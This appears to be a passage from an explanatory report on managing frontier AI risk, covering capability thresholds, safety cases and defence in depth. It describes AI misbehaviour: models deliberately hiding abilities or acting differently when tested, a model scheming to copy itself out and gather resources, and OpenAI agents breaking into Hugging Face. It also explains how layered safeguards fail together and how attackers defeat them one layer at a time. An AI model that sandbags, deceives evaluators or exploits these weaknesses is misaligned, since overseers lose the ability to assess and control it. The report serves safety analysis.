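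The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the more ambitious industry-wide recommendations alone, though it has made some commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

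This argument is partly persuasive, because the total risk depends on every developer, but it also weakens the threshold as a limit on Anthropic's own conduct. The earlier policy aimed to keep the risk from the company's models at an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. The company now accepts that its own measures may fall short of what it thinks the industry needs.

Some of the thresholds became more precise. One covers new chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of having to recruit one of the few relevant specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds worldwide. Anthropic suggests using a world where the best available AI is from 2023 as the baseline, so that the baseline doesn't rise with each new model.

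Anthropic also sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if automation had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, which it takes to mean two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power would normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

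Anthropic used to match each level of AI capability to a fixed set of safeguards, but in its industry-wide recommendations it now mostly asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is under control. It says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests or safeguards will be needed, and acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument.

OpenAI faced a similar problem with a model called Astra. OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, "High" for abilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and "Critical" for abilities that could open up unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help.

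On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and began monitoring all its agentic work for risky actions. By 1 September, after further tests, the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at the Critical level.

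Astra is a better test of if-then commitments than the biological cases, because OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding in less than four weeks. Hacking is easier to test than biology because an evaluator can give a model a copy of a real system and see whether it breaks in, without building anything dangerous in a laboratory.

OpenAI's commitment at the Critical level is less clear. Bengio and colleagues summarised the rule as halting further development until safeguards and security controls met a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and continued other development. The company could fairly reply that it had not yet found the threshold crossed and that the remaining work met the new requirements, though it had written those requirements itself. *OpenAI rewrote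 its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, had already complained that the company had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

The threshold also missed a serious incident. In July 2026, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. The agents' access and supervision evidently mattered as well as their ability, so a capability threshold can't replace an assessment of the whole system. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named the break-in and the Astra results as the two developments behind the company's new safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring required about 20% more computing power and that OpenAI was rewriting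 its framework.

### Whether observable triggers are good enough

Critics object that these thresholds are vague, do not quantify risk, and are written by the companies they bind.

The complaint about vagueness is partly right, since two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps a novice. Developers can reduce this problem by naming the test, the comparison group and the result that would count, much as Anthropic did when it defined a doubling of AI progress. The safeguards are often vaguer than the thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. In the invented example, whether the model was within the limit depended on whether its safeguards stopped 90% or 95% of attackers.

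Figures for risk are also lacking. Bengio found in November 2025 that developers lacked clear methods for defining acceptable risk and linking it to capabilities. Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that a figure for risk would be little use if nobody could reliably tell whether a model exceeded it. Capability tests are imperfect, but developers can already run them, and in 2025 and 2026 they led companies to add safeguards before anyone had agreed on how much risk to tolerate.

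That reply justifies using capability thresholds as triggers, but not the level at which a company sets them, because a threshold of 4 novices in 100 is just as observable as one of 40 in 100. The two positions are therefore compatible. A developer can act on the test result and also publish its estimate of the risk that the threshold represents, even as a rough range, so that others can dispute it.

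The objection that companies set their own thresholds is the hardest to answer, because better tests would not remove the conflict of interest. Setting a threshold before testing helps, but the company can still change it later. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it judged to pose "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk".

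OpenAI's exception and Anthropic's new policy both respond to competition. If a dangerous ability is already widely available, withholding one more model may prevent little harm. However, Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers take into account the risks they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A threshold that applied to all developers would remove that excuse, but no company can impose one on its rivals.

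## Safety cases

A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but someone still has to judge whether the resulting system is safe enough. Several industries expect the developer to show that it is in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a safety case from a checklist of good practices, because a developer can run every recommended test and still release a dangerous product. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its evidence means that the risk is acceptable, and the reader should assume that the system is unsafe until the explanation is convincing.

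### The parts of a safety case

Suppose the hospital that lets nurses ask a chatbot about drug doses has decided to accept an average of one serious injury a year (all figures here are made up). Its safety case would have six parts.

- *Top claim*: the chatbot will cause no more than one serious injury a year on average.
- *Context*: the claim covers this version of the chatbot, used by this hospital's nurses for the next twelve months, with a pharmacist checking every dose.
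- *Sub-claims*: nurses ask at most 100,000 questions a year, the chatbot gets at most 1 in 1,000 wrong, pharmacists miss at most 5% of the errors, and at most 20% of the missed errors cause serious injury.
- *Argument*: as in the hospital's earlier estimate, these four figures multiply to one injury a year, so if every sub-claim is true, the top claim is true as well.
- *Evidence*: the hospital has usage logs, test results, injury records and a trial in which researchers slipped wrong doses into the pharmacists' work.
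- *Defeaters*: these are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. One is that busy pharmacists have started checking doses by asking the same chatbot.

If that habit led pharmacists to miss half of the errors, the expected number of injuries would rise from one a year to ten. The hospital would have to ban the practice, find another check or explain why the doubt does not matter. It would also need a new safety case before letting patients use the chatbot, because the old one covers only nurses.

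Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The argument connecting them is easy to neglect. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises an AI example that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. A low score on a hacking test supports that claim only if someone explains why an attacker would need the skills tested.

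### Safety cases in regulation

In the 2025 edition, Bengio describes an arrangement in which a regulator sets the maximum risk and the developer has to show that its product stays below that level. Usually the developer writes the safety case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker approves or refuses the product. A regulator may both review the safety case and make the decision.

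Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. Other industries followed after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of a whole system. Regulations from 1992 require safety cases for British offshore oil and gas installations, and the Ministry of Defence requires them for all equipment it buys. Railways and aerospace also use them.

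The main alternative to a safety case is a set of specific rules, such as a requirement that every AI developer filter requests about dangerous viruses. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has a filter, but the company complies even if the filter works badly. With a safety case, the developer chooses its own safeguards and has to show that they are good enough. This suits a technology that changes faster than regulators can rewrite rules. However, a safety case takes more work to review and may be partly secret. Approval also depends on the reviewer's judgement, so a weak case may pass.

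Buhl and colleagues conclude that safety cases suit the most advanced AI, partly because developers know more about their models than regulators do. This knowledge gap is also the main danger, because it makes regulators less likely to notice what a developer has left out.

### A worked example

Bengio's example for general-purpose AI is a safety case showing that a system is "incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting", even on unmonitored servers with a great deal of computing power. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. It is demanding because the developer cannot rely on safeguards, but it can cover a model whose weights anyone can download, since it still holds if users remove the safeguards.

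One unacceptable outcome would be a system that copies itself to outside servers and earns money online until it has gathered substantial resources. Letting a model try this would be reckless, so the developer sets it safer "proxy tasks". Clymer and colleagues suggest, for example, having it open an account without help on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Models have improved so much since 2024 that a developer would now need a harder task, but the argument would still have the same six sub-claims.

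| Sub-claim | Evidence it would need | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm, has listed the strategies that users or the system could follow | A documented search by experts in fraud, hacking and AI | The team assumes that the system would pay for servers, but it could steal access to them |
| A system that fails the proxy tasks cannot carry out those strategies | Reasons why each strategy depends on one of the tasks | The system could earn money in a way that needs none of the tested skills |
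| The system fails the tasks even after extra training on them | Its scores after training on examples of people doing the tasks | It succeeds occasionally, and the testers made too few attempts |
| The extra training reliably brings out what the system can do | Experiments in which the same training reveals abilities that researchers already know a model has | The examples are too few or too similar, or the system deliberately hides its ability |
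| The system will still be unable to do the tasks throughout the period of use | Repeated tests, or forecasts that leave room for improvement | Users retrain it or connect it to new tools |
| The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with real attackers and the system itself | A comparison of the team's skills, time and money with those of likely attackers | One attacker finds a method that the team missed |

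The top claim depends on all six sub-claims. If the developer were 95% sure of each, and the doubts were independent, it would be only about 74% sure that all six were true (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). If any sub-claim were false, the developer would no longer have shown that the system was incapable of causing a catastrophe, though a catastrophe would not necessarily follow.

The last sub-claim is the weakest, because Clymer and colleagues accept that any red team will miss some strategies. If 20 testers each spent 500 hours looking for ways to misuse a system, they would search for 10,000 hours in total. A million users who each searched for one minute would total almost 17,000 hours. Some of those users would also have better "scaffolding" (software that helps a model plan or use tools) than the testers had.

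Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers leave a margin of safety by also testing the system on easier versions of each task. If it fails even those, a modest improvement in scaffolding is unlikely to make it dangerous.

The sub-claim about extra training is also doubtful. Clymer and colleagues wrote that researchers did not understand well when such training reveals everything a model can do. This doubt is more serious given the 2026 edition's finding that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently during them.

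The margin of safety disappears as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expected any system that could automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value, to have some of the dangerous abilities. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) contains a similar prediction about systems that could manipulate people. At least one model has already reached this point in hacking. OpenAI concluded in 2026 that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, so OpenAI could not truthfully make an inability argument for Astra in that field.

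The developer then needs a different argument. Clymer and colleagues compare the options to reasons a robber will not steal a diamond. An inability argument is like saying that the robber is a baby. The developer could instead argue that its restrictions would stop the system (the robber is in jail), that the system reliably behaves well (the robber does not steal), or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe (the head of the security company says the diamond is secure). In 2024, Buhl and colleagues found no well-established way to support any of these three alternatives. Developers therefore have the best methods for inability arguments, which they will soon no longer be able to use.

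### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

The 2025 edition describes two limitations of safety cases. The developer may leave out important risks, and reviewers need the expertise and resources to assess the case properly.

The loss of an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft, shows how much an omission can matter. On 2 September 2006, it caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review of 2009. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) said that an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel, and called the loss "an accident waiting to happen".

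The Nimrod's safety case took almost four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave wrote in his review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, that the safety case "missed the key dangers". He found that many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A safety case is prone to it because its writers know from the start what conclusion they are supposed to reach. Haddon-Cave (2017) later listed other faults, including excessive length, obscure language and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. He called the result a culture of "paper safety" to the detriment of real safety.

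Critics also doubt that safety cases work in general. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence for their effectiveness as a regulatory tool. Buhl and colleagues reply that such evidence is hard to produce, and that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. The first point is fair, but practitioners' confidence is weak evidence, because so many of those involved with the Nimrod were confident too.

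A better reply is that a safety case should influence the design. Feakins and colleagues argue that "paper safety" results from doing safety cases badly, and fear that AI developers could repeat the mistake by asking only whether a finished model is safe to release. Buhl and colleagues recommend that a developer sketch its safety case during development, use the gaps in the sketch to choose safeguards, and update the case after release. If someone had identified the Nimrod's hot pipe in an early draft of its safety case, engineers could have moved or covered it.

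Starting early does not remove the bias, because the same people still want the same answer. A language model can also write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that whoever approves a release should have to show that they understand the safety case. That person would have to explain the argument, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. The researchers designed tests for these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.

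### Risk cases

As a remedy, Bengio mentions a "risk case", in which independent experts show how the system could cause harm. Clymer and colleagues, who proposed this for AI, compare it to putting the system on trial. The developer argues that the system is safe, an outside red team argues that it is dangerous, and the regulator decides, ideally after several rounds of argument. They point to the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, where outside experts discuss a product and vote, often with members of the public taking part.

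In the worked example, the developer might argue that its system cannot earn money online because it fails every proxy task. The red team could respond by showing the system earning money another way, or by pointing out a harm that the developer never considered and that a reviewer might miss when reading only the developer's document.

Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities have already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. But the ministry's decision is weak evidence about whether Clymer and colleagues' proposal would work, because it concerned a different idea. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the safety case a "Risk Case", so that its authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues want a second document, written by different people.

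The practical obstacles are more serious. Clymer and colleagues want experts to put at least as much effort into the risk case as into the safety case, and suggest that regulators fund the red teams. Those teams would also need enough access to the model to find its faults, and a company has little reason to give that access to people whose job is to argue against its safety case.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

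Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit safety cases for a general-purpose model in 2025. The safety case's top claim was that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
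2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind supported the first part with published research and its own threat modelling, and the second with tests on proxy tasks. The logic is sound, because if a model needs both abilities to pose this threat, it can't pose it when it lacks either one.

Six outside reviewers then each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised the case's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests. But they found important gaps when they judged the case by the standards of a real release decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one.

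They mainly criticized the first part, arguing that a model would not necessarily need to be very stealthy, because one bad change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

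CrowdStrike is a good counter-example, but Knight Capital is a poor one because it lost less than $500 million. The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Both events were also accidents, so DeepMind could reply that a model trying to cause harm on purpose would have to get past people looking for sabotage. Even so, the CrowdStrike failure shows that access to an important system can matter more than stealth, and DeepMind had offered little evidence to the contrary.

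The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the more important claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. It had also not specified whether the case covered the model alone or the model with its tools and memory, or which parts of Google could use it. A model that helps a small research team poses a different risk from one that edits the code of Android or Google Search.

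The reviewers also wrote three "counter-cases", which are close to risk cases in practice. They argued that DeepMind had relied too heavily on its tests, on human oversight and on evidence about the product alone, without showing that the organisation behind it worked safely. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

One round of review took about four person-months, with little contact between the reviewers and DeepMind. A company under commercial pressure may not wait that long, so Bengio's worry about reviewers' resources is a practical one. Closer contact would help, because the reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing information that DeepMind could have supplied.

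Other published work is less complete or takes a different form. Anthropic has written reports on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and the research organisation METR reviewed them in October 2025 and March 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute has produced safety case sketches and templates, including an argument that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. According to Bengio and colleagues, Frontier AI Safety Frameworks commonly require either a safety case or an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards, so a company can often follow its framework without writing a safety case.

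Businesses that build on these models could use safety cases too. Barrett and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' software. To argue that its robots are safe, the company needs to know what the agent might do wrong. A safety case for the underlying model would help, and the company could include it in its own safety case, but developers do not currently provide these to customers.

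### "Acceptably safe" without a limit

DeepMind's top-level claim depended on the meaning of "severe harm", which its safety case did not define. Elsewhere, the company had described such harm as serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and written that society, not DeepMind, should decide what counts. The reviewers answered that society had not decided, so DeepMind had to state what scale of harm it meant. The reviewers had to supply their own definition before they could review the case.

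DeepMind was right that a company should not settle this question for everyone. But leaving the term undefined did not let society decide, because DeepMind could still release the model.

Whether a safety case succeeds can depend on the risk limit chosen. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% limit on the chance of a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, over the period in which a developer uses or offers a system. In the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10 million or more. For a one-year period of use, the first limit is 10,000 times higher than the second.

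Suppose a developer shows convincingly that its model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing such a disaster in a year.

| Limit | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 over a one-year period of use | Clymer and colleagues | Acceptable, because the risk is 100 times below the limit |
| 1 in 10 million a year | Buhl and colleagues | Unacceptable, because the risk is 100 times above the limit |

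Neither group recommends its figure as a general standard. Two reviewers could accept all of the developer's evidence and every step of its argument and still disagree about whether the model is acceptably safe.

Some developers use a comparison instead of a numerical risk threshold. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, often try to show that their cars are at least as safe as human drivers, a standard that people can understand and check against accident records. General-purpose models have no such obvious point of comparison, because they do many different jobs and some of their possible harms have no human counterpart.

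In conventional safety engineering, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk, within legal limits. For general-purpose AI, the risk owner is usually the company that wants to release the model. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check such decisions before release. Buhl and colleagues advise reviewers to examine the developer's choice of limit as well as its argument. A reviewer can compare the limit with those of other industries and object that it is too loose, but cannot make the developer tighten it.

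## Defence in depth

A developer that cannot argue that its model is incapable of causing harm has to rely on safeguards. No safeguard for general-purpose AI is reliable enough alone. Defence in depth means layering several safeguards, so that if one fails, another can still prevent the harm.

Defence in depth came from military planning, and nuclear engineers made it a principle of safety design. In a typical water-cooled reactor, ceramic pellets hold most of the radioactive material, metal tubes seal in the pellets, a steel vessel encloses the tubes, and a thick containment building surrounds the vessel. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that the industry also relies on surveillance and emergency plans in case normal operation fails. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half of the reactor core melted, but the containment building kept most of the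 radioactive material inside.

The psychologist James Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions under which that safeguard fails, and an accident normally happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes come from mistakes made on the day, such as a nurse misreading a label. Others come from earlier decisions, such as understaffing a hospital's wards. Understaffing can open holes in several slices at once, because a tired nurse is more likely to make the mistake and a tired pharmacist is less likely to catch it.

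### The layers for general-purpose AI

Bengio's November 2025 Key Update groups the safeguards for general-purpose AI into four layers. Someone who wanted a chatbot's help to make a dangerous virus would meet them one after another.

1. *Training.* The developer removes dangerous material from the training data and trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Removing data seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.
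2. *Deployment.* Filters check the user's request and the model's answer. Other monitors examine the model's internal computations or the reasoning it writes before answering.
3. *Monitoring after release.* Watermarks and similar tools help investigators trace harmful material to the model that produced it. Simple editing can remove many of these marks.
4. *Measures in society.* Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and suppliers can check who is buying reagents and laboratory equipment. If an outbreak happens anyway, early detection and stocks of vaccines can limit it.

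Unlike the other layers, the third mostly helps after someone has misused a model. It can stop a second attempt but often cannot stop the first.

The number of layers also depends on how the developer releases the model. If anyone can download the weights, users can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and a little fine-tuning can undo much of its training to refuse harmful requests. The controls on DNA and reagents may then be the only strong layer left. They work the same way whichever model a person uses, and even if the person uses none.

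Both full editions of the International AI Safety Report compare defence in depth to the prevention of infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing are all imperfect, but together they reduce infections substantially. The comparison is good in that the three measures work in different ways, so a new strain that evades the vaccine does not get through a mask more easily. But people who skip one precaution may skip the others too, which leaves some with no protection. The comparison also leaves out deliberate attackers, who can look for the weak point in each layer.

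### The arithmetic of layers

If three safeguards each miss 10% of attempts and fail independently, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to multiply the layers' miss rates and correct the result where they do not fail independently. Reliability engineers often make this correction with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share of each layer's failures, β (beta), has a common cause that defeats every layer at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. For n layers that each miss a share q of attempts, the share that gets through is approximately:

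βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attempts, and a tenth of each layer's failures have a common cause (β = 0.1). The common cause lets through 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of all attempts. The independent failures let through 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.0007. The total is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the 0.1% that would get through if the layers were fully independent.

| Number of layers | Gets through if failures are independent | Gets through if a tenth of failures share a cause |
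|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Because of the common cause, the total cannot fall below 1%, however many layers are added. A fourth layer would reduce it only from 1.07% to 1.01%, whereas halving the common cause would reduce it to about 0.6% with the existing three. Dung and Mai give the extreme case of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If the techniques always failed together, they would do so 10% of the time, which is worse than a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

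A common cause can defeat several safeguards at once, as it did at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in 2011. An earthquake cut off grid power, the tsunami that followed disabled almost all the backup diesel generators, and three reactors melted down. The plant had many generators, but most were in places that the same wave could flood.

### Why AI safeguards may fail together

A developer might build a filter by further training a copy of its chatbot. If the chatbot misreads a disguised request as harmless, the filter may make the same mistake. The hospital pharmacists who checked a chatbot's doses by asking the same chatbot had this problem too.

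Using a different company's model may help less than expected. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that would have been possible if their failures had been independent.

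Methods that look different can also depend on the same assumption. Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions under which they might fail. Three of the techniques that are easiest to use today shared almost all their weaknesses. One of these trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and another uses an AI's ratings instead. Both depend on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one, and both could fail if a model learned to behave well only during training. Dung and Mai based their analysis on their own judgement rather than experiments, and call the results exploratory.

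Two safeguards can also fail together without sharing any flaw, because some harmful requests are hard for any safeguard to recognise. In that case the developer needs safeguards that are better at recognising those requests, whereas the remedy for a shared flaw is a different kind of safeguard.

### Measurements of layered safeguards

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether safeguards for AI agents fail independently. Yang used 1,119 written examples of actions an agent might take, such as deleting a database, and 560 of these were harmful enough to block. The safeguards were four language models acting as judges and a set of 174 fixed rules for detecting suspicious patterns in the text.

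Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If they had failed independently, about 1.1% of the harmful actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge. Yet the rules combined with one of these judges missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

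n = ln(share missed by all layers) ÷ ln(typical share missed by one layer)

By this measure, the two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 layers (ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105)), and the rules and the judge together to about 2.1. Two judges from different companies did little better than two from the same company.

A safeguard's score on its own was therefore a poor guide to how much it added to other safeguards. When Yang gave the rules extra patterns for cloud computing, they missed a fifth fewer harmful actions but caught none that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions, but for each group of three judges, it caught two or three that the group had missed.

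Independence is not enough, however. On examples about cloud computing and similar subjects, which the standard rules did not cover, they missed 53% of the harmful actions. Yang's test found no sign of a connection between the rules and the judges, but it could not prove that they were independent. Nobody in the test was trying to get past the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

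Some judges passed difficult cases to a human reviewer, who acts as another layer of defence. One judge did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Together, the judge and reviewer would miss 1.4% of the harmful actions if the reviewer stopped all 47, and 9.8% if the reviewer stopped none. The true figure depends on the reviewer, and Bengio and colleagues warn that people overseeing AI systems often trust them too much.

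*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied deliberate attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and ran an automated attack that adapted to whichever defences it faced. They tried each of 100 harmful requests three times for each arrangement of safeguards.

The attack succeeded 7 times in 300 with all seven safeguards in place, and 9 times with only the strongest, a separate model that screens requests and answers. That difference is too small to show that the other six helped. Without the strongest safeguard, the other six together let through 57.3% of attacks, compared with 64.7% for the best of them alone. None of the four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair did alone.

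| Safeguards | Missed by one layer | Missed together | Predicted from separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (Yang) | 10.5% each | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Rules and a judge (Yang) | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Seven safeguards (Alotaibi and Ahmed) | 3.0% for the strongest | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| The same without the strongest (Alotaibi and Ahmed) | 64.7% for the strongest | 57.3% | 47.3% |

Yang's predictions assume that safeguards fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed's predictions are less optimistic because they count the requests that got past every safeguard when each was tested separately against the attack. Even so, the six safeguards together did worse than predicted.

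The main reason for the poor results was that four of the seven safeguards hardly ever changed the model's response to an attack. Much of the overlap in failures also arose because some requests were much easier than others to get the model to answer. A second type of attack got past the strongest safeguard 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first. These results are for old models and particular settings, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The results are more useful for showing that developers need to test attacks against all the layers together, because testing each layer separately can make the whole arrangement look safer than it is.

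A test of a more recent commercial system gave better results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers tried to find a method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a method as a serious flaw if it worked on more than five of the questions.

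| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter for requests and another for answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A probe of the model's internal activity, backed by a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The single filter apparently did better than the two separate ones. This makes sense because an answer can look harmless without the question, so two filters that each check half of a conversation can both miss something that is obvious from the whole. But testers found few flaws. At the first system's rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, so finding two could be partly luck. The difference between the second and third systems could easily be chance.

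There is better evidence that the probe and the filter complement each other. On about 7,000 recorded conversations from earlier attacks, their errors overlapped less than those of two filters, and combining the probe with the filter worked substantially better than using either alone. The probe reads the model's internal activity while the filter reads the text, so this result fits Yang's finding that different kinds of safeguard combine well.

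Two safeguards in a row are not always two layers of defence. To save money, the filter in the final system examines only conversations that the probe has flagged, so an attack that the probe misses never reaches the filter. If each missed 10% of attacks independently and the system blocked only what both caught, 19% would get through, compared with 1% if either could block an attack by itself. Anthropic reduces this problem by setting the probe to flag far more than the system blocks. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the filter, and the system would have refused 0.05%.

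Attackers can also work on the layers one at a time. Suppose each of three independent layers misses one attempt in ten. An attacker relying on luck to get past all three at once would need about 1,000 attempts. An attacker who could tell which layer had stopped them, and keep whatever worked against the earlier ones, might need only about 30. Bengio reported in the November 2025 update that attacks designed to break each layer in this way can defeat several layers of safeguards. A developer can make such attacks harder by not revealing which layer blocked a request.

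### From advice to common practice

In the 2025 edition, Bengio called defence in depth "helpful" for managing the risks of general-purpose AI, but wrote that such methods were "unlikely to be sufficient on their own". By November, he was describing it as a strategy developers were adopting. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that several Frontier AI Safety Frameworks refer to it, and that developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with filters and other monitors.

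This is a change in what developers do, and it doesn't show that the 2025 warning was wrong. The two later reports state that layering imperfect safeguards "can offer much stronger protection". That is true if the layers fail for different reasons, and the 2026 edition makes this part of its description by calling the layers "independent". The measurements by Yang and by Alotaibi and Ahmed, published after that edition, suggest that developers should test for independence before relying on it.

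### Why layers do less against systemic risks

The 2025 edition describes defence in depth as generally insufficient for systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, and the 2026 edition says it may play a smaller role for these risks. The November update deals mainly with misuse and malfunctions.

Layers of defence work by stopping harmful events, so they may not prevent a systemic risk that involves no such event. Suppose an insurance company uses a chatbot to answer letters that 40 clerks used to answer. Every reply is accurate and polite, so there is nothing for the filters to block. If thousands of companies do the same, many clerks may struggle to find work, although no single reply caused the problem. The developer could prevent this only by blocking the use that makes the chatbot valuable.

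Society can still prepare for such effects. Bengio and colleagues suggest monitoring which occupations are at risk, paying unemployment insurance, and retraining people who lose their jobs. They also call this resilience defence in depth, which seems to conflict with their doubts about systemic risks. But these measures mostly help people cope with a change already happening. They are not successive chances to stop the same event, so multiplying their miss rates makes no sense.

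Societal measures can also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. Retraining has a similar weakness if the jobs people retrain for are also disappearing.

### When to stop adding layers

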